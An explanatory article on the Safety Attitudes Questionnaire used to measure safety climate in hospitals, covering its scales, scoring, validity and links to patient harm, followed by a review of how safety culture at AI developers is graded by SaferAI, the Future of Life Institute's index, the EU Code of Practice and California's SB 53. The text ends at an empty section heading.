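# The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire and the measurement of safety culture at AI labs

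## How does the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire measure safety culture?

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) is a staff survey that measures how safe health workers think their workplace is. Nurses, doctors, pharmacists, technicians and ward clerks mark how far they agree with short statements about teamwork, errors, management and fatigue. The organisers pool the answers by work unit, such as one intensive care unit. Bryan Sexton, Eric Thomas and Robert Helmreich developed the survey at the University of Texas, and *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire* (Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard account of it. Hospitals use the results to compare units, find the ones that need help and check whether an attempt at improvement changed anything.

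Some people now want to measure safety culture at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Nobody appears to have published a plan to give the SAQ itself to a lab's staff, but there are some looser proposals and one independent staff survey. Judging any of them takes some knowledge of what the SAQ measures in hospitals, and how well.

### Culture and climate

The phrase "safety culture" first appeared in the literature in 1987, according to *Measuring Safety Climate in Primary Care Offices* (2008), a study of eight medical practices in New York State. SAQ researchers tend to repeat a definition from Britain's Health and Safety Commission, which says roughly that safety culture is the shared values, attitudes, competencies and habits that determine how an organisation handles safety. Safety climate is a narrower term for what the members of a group currently perceive about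 safety in their workplace.

A survey such as the SAQ can measure only safety climate. Sexton and colleagues, who developed the SAQ, reason that perceptions belong to both climate and culture, but that a questionnaire generally cannot capture the behaviour, values and competencies that make up the rest of a culture. They therefore write "climate", while many hospitals and journals write "culture" and treat the two words as synonyms. A nurse can sincerely report that colleagues discuss their mistakes, but an observer would have to watch them to find out whether they do, and how well. Anthropologists do study workplaces that way, but the method takes too much labour for a hospital that wants to measure every ward each year.

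Climate is also a property of groups. The authors call one person's attitude an opinion, and use "climate" only for the pooled attitudes of everyone in a unit. So it matters whether the scores are sound measures of units, and not just of the individuals in them.

### From the cockpit to the ward

The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ) began in aviation. Researchers had found that most airline accidents came from breakdowns between crew members, such as a failure to speak up, so they wrote the Flight Management Attitudes Questionnaire to measure what crews thought about these issues. *Teamwork and Safety Attitudes in Complex Aortic Surgery at a Dutch Hospital* recounts that this questionnaire refined an older one, the Cockpit Management Attitudes Questionnaire, and that intensive care was the first part of medicine to adopt a version. The SAQ reworks that intensive care version.

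Only a quarter of the aviation items were kept when the questionnaire was adapted for health care. To replace the rest, Sexton and colleagues talked to health workers and subject experts and drew on two existing models, one of clinical risk and one of the quality of care. They produced more than 100 new items on four themes: safety climate, teamwork climate, stress recognition and organisational climate. In pilot surveys, the first three themes held together, but organisational climate kept splitting into perceptions of management, job satisfaction and working conditions. The SAQ therefore has six scales, each a set of items that researchers score together to measure one thing. The scales contain 40 items in total, and another 20 stayed on the form because the managers who saw the pilot results found them interesting.

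The 60 items fill both sides of one sheet and take 10 to 15 minutes to complete. Each has five possible answers, scored from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). One item reads "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient". Another states that in this unit "it is difficult to speak up if I perceive a problem" with patient care. Scorers reverse the answers to negative items like the second one, changing a 5 to a 1 and a 4 to a 2, so that a higher number always means a more favorable answer.

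The University of Texas's health centre in Houston (UTHealth Houston) now distributes a short form with 36 items. Its *Safety Attitudes Questionnaire Short Form Scale Items* lists 31 of them under the six scales. *A dissonant scale* (Taylor and Pandian, 2013) gives the wording of the items, grouped by scale.

| Scale | Items (short form) | What the items cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teamwork climate | 6 | Speaking up, asking questions, settling disagreements, support from colleagues |
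| Safety climate | 7 | How the unit handles errors, feedback and safety concerns |
| Job satisfaction | 5 | Liking the job, pride in the unit, morale |
| Stress recognition | 4 | Whether fatigue and workload impair the respondent's own performance |
| Perceptions of management | 5 | Support and information from managers (staff answer once for the unit and once for the hospital) |
| Working conditions | 4 | Staffing, training, supervision, access to clinical information |

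### Scoring

UTHealth Houston's *Short Form Scoring Key* sets out the arithmetic. Answers count from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and each respondent gets a score from 0 to 100 on each scale:

scale score = (mean of the items − 1) × 25

Someone who answers "neutral" to every item scores 50, and someone who answers "agree slightly" to every item scores 75. A unit's percent positive is the share of its respondents who score 75 or more, meaning that they agree on average.

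Two units can have the same mean score but very different percentages of positive scores. Suppose that in an invented unit of ten people, everyone agrees slightly with four items on a five-item scale and is neutral on the fifth. Each person averages 3.8, which converts to a score of 70. That is below the cutoff for a positive score, so the unit's percent positive is zero. In a second invented unit of ten, six people agree strongly with every item and score 100, while four disagree slightly with every item and score 25. The mean is again 70, but 60% are positive. The second unit does far better on percent positive, even though four of its members see a problem.

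Users of the questionnaire disagree about which score to use. In New South Wales, the Clinical Excellence Commission's *Culture Survey Measurement* (2020) sorts scale scores into bands, with scores above 80 rated "excellent" and those below 50 "poor". Both invented units would be rated "high average". *Assessing Safety Culture in Pharmacies*, a Swedish study that Sexton co-wrote, uses percent positive instead, treating 80% or more as a strong consensus and less than 60% as a sign that the unit needs improvement. By that rule, the contented unit clearly needs improvement, while the divided one narrowly avoids that rating. The Swedish team produced scores only for pharmacies with at least five respondents and a response rate of at least 60%, to protect confidentiality and make sure they heard from most of the staff. With only five respondents, one person's change of mind can still move the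 percent positive by 20 points.

### The 2006 results

Sexton and colleagues reported six rounds of surveys from 2000 to 2003. They received 10,843 of 16,184 questionnaires (67%) from 203 units in the United States, the United Kingdom and New Zealand. Of those units, 179 were intensive care units and only two were operating room settings, so the published benchmarks describe intensive care much better than other parts of a hospital.

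The most useful finding was how much units differed. Overall, one respondent in five agreed that it was difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care, but the share ranged from none in some units to half in others. A few of the extremes may come from small units, but the average unit had about 53 respondents, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a range that wide. A hospital-wide average would hide these differences. Sexton and colleagues compare a hospital to a corporation made up of separate organisations, and note that in aviation, too, fleets and departments within one airline generally differed more than airlines did.

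### How good is the measurement?

The 2006 paper concludes that the SAQ has "good psychometric properties", which is a claim about its reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently the items of a scale measure the same thing. According to UF/IFAS Extension's *The Savvy Survey #6d*, a guide to writing questionnaires, two signs of reliability are that people give the same answers over time and that they answer similar questions alike. Researchers usually express the agreement between similar questions as a coefficient, most often Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect and .70 is the customary minimum. A score is valid if it measures what its users say it measures and supports the use they make of it. If all the staff on a ward gave the same flattering answers out of fear, the ward's score would be reliable but not valid.

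*Assessing the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ), German language version* distinguishes three kinds of validity evidence: item content, the internal structure of the answers, and the relation of the scores to other variables. The 2006 paper deals mainly with internal structure and cites other researchers' studies for links between the scores and patient outcomes.

Researchers study internal structure with factor analysis, which identifies items whose answers rise and fall together. If people who find it easy to ask questions also tend to say that colleagues settle disagreements well, a single underlying factor, such as teamwork, may explain both answers. Exploratory factor analysis derives the groupings from the data, while in confirmatory factor analysis researchers fix the groupings in advance and check how closely they reproduce the correlations in the data. Sexton and colleagues ran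 a multilevel confirmatory analysis, which makes that check both for differences between people in the same unit and for differences between units.

The questionnaire's developers found that their 40-item model did not fit well enough, so they removed ten weak items, one after another, until most of the fit statistics were acceptable. Because they used the same answers to choose the items and to test the model, the final figures probably overstate the fit a little. One statistic, the SRMR, was still too high between units. It is roughly the average gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts, so smaller is better, and the developers had set .10 as the limit. The SRMR was .04 within units but .17 between units, which is the level at which they tell hospitals to use the questionnaire.

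The paper lists the poor fit between units among its limitations. It says the SRMR is "not surprisingly" larger than desirable, and that further work on the scales could improve the fit between units without making the measurement of individuals worse. Elsewhere it notes that the six factors overlap less between units than between individuals, and concludes that the scales are more diagnostic when hospitals use them for units. That argument is shaky because it relies on the same between-unit model that fits badly. However, the between-unit half of the analysis has only 203 units, while the other half has more than 10,000 people. Small samples tend to raise the SRMR, so the true misfit may be milder than .17 suggests.

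The reliability figure of .90 is for the whole questionnaire. Such coefficients rise with the number of items, so a long form can reach .90 even if some of its scales are poor. Haerkens, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of the Dutch language version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ-NL)*, surveyed 1,314 hospital staff and got .87 overall, but only .65 for perceptions of management and .57 for working conditions. Without one item, working conditions would have reached .70. In the New York practices, perceptions of management was again the weak scale, at .58 for all staff and .40 for nurses. *Measuring Safety Climate in Primary Care Offices* gives a plausible explanation. The items were written for workplaces where management is a separate and more distant group, but in a small practice it is one or two people who work alongside everyone else.

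### The odd scale out

Critics want to remove the stress recognition scale more often than any other. It uses items such as "I am less effective at work when fatigued", and its designers treat a high score as good because it shows that staff know how tiredness affects their work. Taylor and Pandian examined the correlations between the six scales in two datasets, of 1,406 and 902 respondents. The other five scales correlated with one another at between .53 and .80, but their correlations with stress recognition were close to zero, between −.17 and .03. Taylor and Pandian recommend leaving stress recognition out of any overall score and treating it as a separate measure.

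The wording of the stress recognition items probably explains much of this. Most items on the other scales are about the unit or the hospital, while the stress items are about the respondent's own limits, and Sexton told Taylor and Pandian that the scale reflects individual attitudes more than any consensus in the unit. It is also unclear what a high score means. Staff may have learned that stress is dangerous, or they may read the items as asking how stressed they are now. Sexton and colleagues had reported that intensive care units with high stress recognition scores asked more often for extra staff, but this fits either reading, because exhausted people would also ask for extra staff.

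Researchers disagree about whether a high or low score on the stress recognition scale is better. UTHealth Houston's key does not reverse-score the four stress items, but *Evaluation of safety attitudes of hospitals and the effects of demographic factors* reverse-scores all of them. In *Revelation of the mediation role of moral sensitivity on safety attitude*, a study of critical care nurses, a lower score on the scale counts as a better attitude. Stress recognition results from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper scored the scale.

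### Do the six factors travel?

The questionnaire's six-factor model mostly fits data from hospitals. The German version fitted it in two Swiss university hospitals, with a comparative fit index (CFI, where higher is better) of .944. Bekele, Berhe and colleagues (2024), in *Validation study of the Amharic version Safety Attitudes Questionnaire (SAQ)*, got .923 in public hospitals in Addis Ababa. Haerkens and colleagues got .91 in Dutch hospitals and called the fit good, although they had said beforehand that they wanted a figure close to .95.

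Outside hospitals, the questionnaire's items group into different factors. For *The psychometric properties of the ‘safety attitudes questionnaire’ in out-of-hours primary care* (2017), Smits, Keizer and colleagues gave a 62-item outpatient version to staff at Dutch evening and weekend services, where family doctors and triage nurses see urgent cases. The grouping of items that had worked in Norway did not fit. An exploratory analysis then produced five factors from 27 items, and neither stress recognition nor working conditions was among them. Slovenian researchers had found five factors with the same names, but only 12 of the Dutch items belonged to the same factor as in Slovenia.

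One of the five Dutch factors, which Smits and colleagues named "communication openness", is somewhat suspect. Its three items cover speaking up, discussing errors and disagreeing with senior doctors, and its alpha is only .49. All three are negatively worded. Smits and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to express negative opinions, so the items may correlate partly because of how they are phrased. They also point out that three-item scales tend to have low alphas. The item on speaking up, perhaps the most informative in the SAQ, is among those most exposed to these problems.

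The Dutch language is unlikely to be the cause, because responses from hospital staff in the same country had reproduced the six factors a year earlier. The setting or the different version of the form may be the cause. Smits and colleagues advise against relying on comparisons of factor scores between countries and suggest comparing single items instead.

### What has replaced it

The original SAQ is still in use, sometimes in settings far from its original one. *Hospital safety culture in Australia* reports the answers of 669 veterinary professionals. The SAQ's developers at UTHealth Houston now recommend the short form and typically use only the first 13 items, which make up the teamwork and safety climate scales.

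Sexton, now at Duke University, has revised the survey more thoroughly. In *SCORE*, Sexton, Frankel and colleagues (2019) introduced a successor whose name stands for Safety, Communication, Operational Reliability, and Engagement. They had come to think that burnout and work-life balance were critical to improving care and that the widely used safety surveys missed both. They also wanted to measure psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or admit confusion at work, which the SAQ covered only in scattered items. The new teamwork scale keeps three old items, rewords one that mentioned only doctors and nurses, and adds three about communication breakdowns and difficult colleagues. The new safety climate scale keeps five old items and adds two about leaders. In a 2015 sample from Michigan, the alphas were .82 for teamwork and .87 for safety climate, compared with .79 and .76 for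 the old versions in 2006 samples.

Staff answer SCORE's burnout items twice, once about themselves and once about "the people in this work setting". This separates a personal state from a shared perception, which the stress recognition scale had failed to do.

The newest version, presented in Sexton (2025), *Psychological Safety Culture Survey*, has only eight items and drops stress recognition. Three items from the teamwork scale and three from the safety climate scale form a psychological safety scale, with an alpha of .80 and a CFI of .97. The other two items measure local leadership and readiness to improve, one each. Sexton justifies the leadership item by its correlation of .92 with the full leadership scale, but that scale includes the item, which inflates the correlation.

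Sexton's benchmarks also update the figures for the speaking-up item. In the average work setting, 62% of staff disagree that it is difficult to speak up. The remaining 38% include people who answered "neutral", so that figure cannot be compared directly with the one in five from 2006. With the top and bottom tenth excluded, the share who disagree ranges from 35% to 86% across work settings, but only from 50% to 73% across whole facilities. Work settings vary more partly because smaller groups give noisier results.

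## Do higher scores go with less harm?

Hospitals that give the SAQ every year assume that units with higher scores harm fewer patients. In their 2006 account of the questionnaire, Sexton and colleagues reported that in a Michigan programme for intensive care units, the units with the highest scores later had the lowest rates of bloodstream infection. But they gave no figures, and their source was a personal communication from Peter Pronovost, a patient safety researcher. Researchers have since published dozens of studies of climate scores and patient harm. Most find some link, but it is usually weak and appears only for some outcomes and scales.

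### Infections

*The Correlation Between Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Safety Culture and Quality* (Profit, Sharek and colleagues, 2018) matched the SAQ answers of 2,073 staff in 44 Californian units to the records of 6,253 infants who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. It used nine measures of care, including survival, infection, lung disease and growth, and adjusted all but one for how ill the infants were at birth. Only infection had a statistically significant link to SAQ scores. Units where more staff rated teamwork positively had fewer infections, with a correlation of .39, so teamwork scores account for about 15% of the variation in infection rates between units. The correlation for safety climate was .29, on the edge of significance. A composite of all nine measures had no clear relation to either scale (.14 and .02).

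Two scales and nine measures gave 18 correlations, and about one of them would be significant by chance alone. The infection result is less likely to be due to chance, because Profit and colleagues had expected it and studies in adult intensive care had found something similar. The other results are also inconclusive. With only 44 units, a correlation has to reach about .30 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between safety climate and survival, which had a correlation of .24. Profit and colleagues suggest that staff may connect infections with concrete habits such as washing their hands, while an infant's growth depends on a longer and less visible process of care.

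A much larger study, *Evaluation of the association between Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture (HSOPS)* (Meddings, Reichert and colleagues, 2016), examined two national American programmes to prevent infections from catheters. After exclusions, the first programme, for lines into large veins, had 598 units, and the second, for urinary catheters, had 675. The study used HSOPS, the SAQ's main rival, which has 42 items covering 12 dimensions. Units with better HSOPS scores did not have significantly lower infection rates, either at the start or over time. Infection rates fell by 47% in the first programme and 23% in the second, but in the first programme's intensive care units the average teamwork score also fell, from 85 to 82, as did overall perceptions of safety, from 60 to 56.

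Meddings and colleagues conclude that hospitals may be able to cut infections through technical steps, such as a standard way of inserting catheters, without improving their culture. They also say the culture may have improved without HSOPS detecting it. Another worry is that only 24% of active units in the first programme and 43% in the second supplied survey results, and those units may well differ from the rest.

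### Deaths and complications

Results for deaths and complications are also mixed, even among studies that used the SAQ and took their outcomes from patient records. *Intensive care unit safety culture and outcomes* (Huang, Clermont and Kong, 2010) found a moderate correlation between perceived safety culture and outcomes in 30 American intensive care units. According to a review of the field, *The association between patient safety culture and adverse events* (Vikan, Haugen and colleagues, 2023), units with better perceptions of management had lower mortality, and units with a better safety climate had shorter stays. The perceptions of management scale, however, had low reliability in other settings.

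Two surgical studies that Vikan and colleagues summarise reached different results on whether hospitals with higher SAQ scores have fewer complications. In 2007, Davenport's team compared the SAQ answers of 6,083 staff in 52 hospitals with the outcomes of 57,880 patients. They found no significant link between climate scores and deaths or complications, although hospitals where staff reported better communication with doctors had fewer complications. In 2019, Odell's team used a modified SAQ in 49 hospitals and found fewer complications where the composite score was higher, but no difference in deaths. That same year, Brubakk's team reported that Norwegian hospital units with a poorer safety climate had higher seven-day mortality.

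Vikan and colleagues collected 34 studies and report that 76% found fewer adverse events where scores were higher. That figure overstates the evidence, because it counts the study of newborns as positive based on one measure out of nine and omits the big null result from the catheter programmes. Some of the most striking correlations come from tiny samples. Fan's team compared seven hospitals in Minnesota and found correlations as strong as −.96 between HSOPS scores and infections after colon surgery, which is hard to believe when the correlation across 44 newborn units was .39. A small study can reach significance only with a very large correlation, and Profit and colleagues warn that the published literature may lean towards positive findings. When Groves pooled ten earlier studies in 2013, the combined association was not significant.

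### Who reports the harm

Seven of the 34 studies relied on nurses' estimates of harm instead of records. Nurses rated their unit's climate and, on the same questionnaire, estimated how often errors, falls or infections had happened over the past year. Six of the seven studies found a link between the two. In a Korean survey of 1,923 nurses, for example, those who gave their workgroup a better climate score had 27% lower odds of reporting an error.

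Asking the same staff about both climate and harm inflates the link between them, a problem known as same-source bias. A nurse who is exhausted or resents the ward manager may answer all the questions gloomily, while a colleague who wants the ward to look good may answer them all generously. The answers on climate and harm will then correlate even if climate has no effect on harm. Surveys that ask staff about the climate and about their own behaviour, such as whether they follow procedures, have the same flaw. Researchers can avoid it by taking outcomes from records or by asking one group of staff about climate and another about behaviour.

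Records have a different weakness, because many incidents enter them only if somebody speaks up. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit which suggested that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline. A workforce that fears discipline can therefore have both a poor climate score and few recorded incidents. This may explain why one American study in Vikan's review found more reported falls where staff felt better supported by management. In another, emergency departments with higher scores had more "intercepted near misses", meaning errors that somebody caught in time. Either result could be a sign of good safety practice, but would look bad in a simple count of incidents. Deaths are a better measure in this respect, since a hospital can hardly fail to notice them, but many deaths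 have nothing to do with safety.

### A trial that measured attitudes

An experiment could settle whether a better climate prevents harm. Researchers would improve the climate in randomly chosen units and check whether fewer patients were harmed there than in the rest. *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known randomised trial in this area. The researchers tested whether visits from senior managers improve the climate, but collected no data on errors or injuries.

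Thomas and colleagues ran the trial in one large teaching hospital in Houston, randomly assigning 11 units to receive walk rounds and 12 to carry on as usual. A vice president or assistant vice president visited each of the 11 units three times, about four weeks apart, and asked staff questions such as whether anything had nearly harmed a patient recently. Twelve themes came up, and the hospital acted on eight of them before staff repeated the Safety Climate Survey, a 21-item questionnaire related to the SAQ. The researchers left out doctors, many of whom spent too little time on any one unit to notice a change.

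The randomised comparison between units found no effect. After the visits, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.33 out of 100 and nurses in the control units 77.93. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that walk rounds improve attitudes, because the 85 nurses in visited units who remembered taking part averaged 81.01, compared with 74.88 for 198 nurses in the control units who had not taken part. This second comparison is much weaker because nurses were not randomly assigned to attend. The visits happened only during the day, so night staff missed them, and some day nurses were too busy or chose not to come. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that nurses who had time to talk to an executive may have been happier with their unit to begin with.

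The trial was small and short, so it does not rule out a benefit from longer or more frequent visits. But it suggests that a few conversations with executives will not change a whole unit's score, even when organisers ask each attendee to tell two colleagues about the conversation.

### Injuries in other industries

In other industries, researchers usually compare climate scores with injuries to the workers themselves. In the meta-analysis *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley and colleagues (2009) found that group safety climate had a stronger association with accidents and injuries than the other factors they examined, including individuals' own perceptions of climate. That supports pooling SAQ answers by unit. One person's view of a workplace reflects their temperament and experiences, and the effects of these partly cancel out when a group's answers are averaged.

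The correlations are modest. Beus and colleagues quote a 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke that found a correlation of −.33 between safety climate and injuries when researchers measured climate first, and −.22 when the injuries came first. A correlation of −.33 means that climate accounts for about 11% of the variation in injuries. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 61 in every 100 workplaces with a below-average climate would have above-average injuries, compared with 39 in every 100 with an above-average climate. This would be useful to an insurer or a regulator with thousands of workplaces to inspect, but of very little use for judging any one of them.

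Beus and colleagues also object that most researchers had treated past injuries as a stand-in for future ones, even though an injury can itself lower the next survey's score. Suppose a worker loses a finger in a press, and the crew learns that the machine's guard was missing and that the supervisor knew. On the next survey, they rate management lower. A researcher who then compares the score with the previous year's injuries will find a correlation, even if the score could not have predicted the accident. This problem, called reverse causation, also affects the study of newborns, because its clinical data ran from about a year and a half before the survey to about a year and a half after it.

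In their meta-analysis, Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted a group's later safety climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Clarke found the opposite, but combined studies of groups with studies of individuals, so the newer analysis by Beus and colleagues is probably more reliable. Both analyses found some link between climate and later injuries. The link was weaker when injuries were counted over a longer period, perhaps because staff, equipment and the climate itself had changed. Perceptions of management's commitment to safety were the most robust predictor of injuries.

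The measured link between safety climate and injuries also depends on which items a survey includes. Some climate surveys ask how dangerous the work is, but offshore drilling and firefighting are dangerous however good the climate is. Beus and colleagues found inflated links with injuries in surveys that included irrelevant items like these, and weaker links in surveys that left out parts of safety climate.

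### From small leaks to large explosions

Injuries to individual workers are a poor guide to fires, explosions and toxic releases, which can have different causes. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, studied those events directly. They compared survey answers from 7,728 employees with company records of incidents in the year before and the year after the survey. The employees worked at 62 sites of one multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals.

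Of 12 survey items, only three had any significant correlation with spills and other environmental incidents. The most consistent was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site". Sites that scored well on it tended to have fewer moderately serious incidents, with a correlation of −.28 for the year before the survey and −.42 for the year after. Correlations with environmental incidents were all close to zero for an item that looks far more relevant to a disaster, on whether operators have the power to shut equipment down when a safety device fails.

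The housekeeping result is plausible, since a tidy site may be one where people fix leaks early. It may also be partly due to chance. The table for environmental incidents alone has 96 correlations, of which seven are significant, and chance would produce about five. Even if the link is real, the similar figures before and after the survey suggest that some lasting feature of a site, such as its age or maintenance budget, could explain both the tidiness and the low number of spills. Payne and colleagues left out the company's most serious incidents, such as those with more than $150,000 of property damage, because there were too few to analyse.

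This is a general problem, because the accidents that matter most are too rare to correlate with survey scores. The evidence on them consists mostly of individual cases. Beus (2019) notes that investigators and researchers have blamed poor safety climates for both the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. It is easier to blame the safety climate after an accident than to identify the problem before one, but in a few cases someone had surveyed the staff beforehand.

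Managers at the Texas City refinery commissioned a study of its safety culture from the consultancy Telos, which reported in January 2005. Workers told the consultants that production and budgets came before safety, and many feared a catastrophe. On 23 March 2005 an explosion killed 15 people. The survey had revealed the danger to the refinery's leaders, but in two months they did not fix problems that had built up over years.

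Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships and rigs, surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon in mid-March 2010 for the rig's owner, Transocean. According to the US national commission that investigated the spill, the reviewers judged the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. However, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The well blew out on 20 April, killing 11 people. An average score could have looked reassuring even though the answers about reprisals were a serious warning. Transocean had only about five weeks to act on the survey before the blowout, so this is a weaker example of managers ignoring what their staff had told them.

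A staff survey gave a favourable picture of safety culture on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, before an uncontrolled gas blowout there in November 2004. Nobody died, but the blowout could have destroyed the platform. Stian Antonsen's *Safety Culture Assessment* (2009) compared the survey with the later investigations, which found widespread failures in planning, following procedures and understanding risk. Surveys can miss such failures because a crew that has grown used to shortcuts may sincerely agree that it works safely.

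These cases need different remedies. A company in Snorre Alpha's position needs other sources of evidence, such as audits and direct observation, because its staff do not report the problem. At Texas City, another survey would have added little. The refinery needed someone with the authority and money to act on the first survey, and perhaps to stop production until the repairs were done.

Three cases cannot show how often surveys give a useful warning, because people chose to study them after something had gone wrong. To work that out, researchers would also need data from sites that had no accident, both those with alarming results and those with good ones. False alarms are almost unavoidable when accidents are rare. If one of 1,000 refineries had a disaster each year, and a survey put 100 of them in its worst category, 99 of those 100 would have no disaster that year even if the disaster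 always struck a refinery in that category.

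## How is safety culture at AI developers assessed today, and what has been proposed?

Hospitals have had standard questionnaires on safety climate for two decades, but AI labs have no equivalent. Outsiders judge a lab's safety culture mostly from the policies it publishes, its answers to questionnaires and what former employees tell journalists. David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) discusses what AI companies could learn from other fields and identifies obstacles such as disagreement over which risks matter most and a lack of standard safety practices. Since then, several groups have begun to grade the companies, and a few have proposed asking employees about safety culture.

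### Published policies

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks describing how they plan to identify and manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The study came from SaferAI, a nonprofit that applies risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

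Three of the criteria concern culture: the tone that leaders set, whether staff can speak up, and "risk culture", which is about building awareness of risk into everyday work. On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA scored highest, with 75%, for safety drills, risk-aware practices in engineers' daily work, and interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs. Anthropic scored 50% for requiring regular information security training for staff, which is fairly weak evidence about culture.

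xAI also got 50%, partly because its framework mentions a possible survey of employees. But that survey would ask them for their views and projections of important developments in AI. Good forecasts could help xAI prepare for new risks, but they would not reveal whether an engineer is afraid to report one. NVIDIA's interviews come closer to a safety climate survey, although an engineer who talks to the company's own interviewers is unlikely to be anonymous.

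Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and they warn that a company's practice may be better or worse than its written commitments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all issued new versions of their frameworks, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 2025 scores are therefore best read as a record of how little the first frameworks contained about culture.

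### Companies' own answers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using public evidence and a questionnaire that the institute emailed to the companies in April. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

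Of the 34 questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, including who investigates a report, whom the policy protects and which forms of retaliation it forbids. The rest cover outside testing, the use of models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. None covers whether the company surveys its own staff about safety. The whistleblowing questions produced little new information because Google DeepMind and Z.ai ticked an option for "no changes since last year" and skipped them.

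The Future of Life Institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. All nine companies got zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work, for instance by counting cases of retaliation or asking people who reported concerns whether they were satisfied with the outcome. The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so some companies may keep such figures without publishing them.

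SaferAI and the institute reached very different results for some companies:

| Company | Speak-up culture in the safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 (Future of Life Institute) | Governance and accountability grade (Future of Life Institute) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | B |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | C |

Much of the gap comes from which documents each group counted. OpenAI's safety framework has little on protecting people who speak up, but the institute gave the company credit for its separate public policy on raising concerns. In its framework, xAI promises to protect whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies. But xAI has no public whistleblowing policy, and since it did not answer the 2026 questionnaire, the institute had to rely on its answers from the previous edition. These differences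 would be useful to a lawyer, but they are much less informative about whether xAI's engineers are more willing to speak up than OpenAI's.

One of the index's 37 indicators, "reporting culture", does address that question. The institute's notes on best practice for this indicator include at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". This is probably the clearest numerical target for safety climate set for AI labs. It is fairly demanding by hospital standards, since in Sexton's benchmarks only 62% of staff in the average work setting disagree that it is difficult to speak up. The comparison is rough because the two statements are worded differently.

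A more serious weakness, which the SAQ's developers would recognise, is that a lab could meet a company-wide target even if everyone who tests its models for dangerous capabilities were afraid to raise concerns. Suppose 100 of a lab's 2,000 employees do this testing. If all 100 were afraid, the lab would still reach 70% as long as 1,400 of the other 1,900 employees felt safe. Many of those 1,900 might work in sales or recruitment and rarely have a safety concern to raise. A target for each unit would expose the problem, provided the company reported small teams' results without revealing who gave which answer.

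In practice, the panel's evidence consisted mostly of lawsuits, leaks and dismissals, some of which have little to do with AI safety. For example, the entry for Google DeepMind includes a Google sales employee's claim, dismissed by a judge, that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's misconduct. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, the institute found no public record of whistleblowing or retaliation. As with a lack of injury reports in other industries, this could mean that staff have nothing to complain about or that they are afraid to complain. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue safety culture.

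### What European rules ask for

Anonymous staff surveys also appear in an official European Union text, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which covers the most capable models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" and to ensure that the people responsible for managing systemic risks (roughly, large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities) take a reasoned and balanced approach to them.

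The code then gives seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. One is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know which channels to use and understand the company's safety framework. Others include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who informs the authorities. The code joins these with "and/or", so a company can sign it, point to some of the indicators and never survey its staff.

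The code is also vaguer about culture than about organisation. Samwald and colleagues list conditions for the division of responsibilities, such as a board committee that oversees systemic risk, and a company that meets all of them is presumed to have done enough. They list no such conditions for culture, which leaves companies free to choose methods that suit them but makes a breach hard to prove.

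Signing the code is voluntary. The binding duties are in the AI Act, and under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for these models since August 2026, which gives companies more reason to take their commitments seriously. But they are still not required to run surveys, which the code lists only as an example.

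If a company did run such a survey, the public might never see the results. Signatories give the EU's AI Office access to their frameworks and keep further records that it can request, but they have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Some of the three findings in the survey example would also be easier for a company to produce than others. An afternoon of training could teach everyone which channels exist and what the framework contains, but it would do much less to make people comfortable using the channels.

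The code's language already appears in templates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer to show what a company might write, and it includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture.

American state law has focused on reporting channels instead. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to let certain employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company, and to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report. Such channels are valuable, but they collect concerns only from people who choose to use them, while a survey can also reach people who noticed a problem and did not report it.

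### Asking the staff

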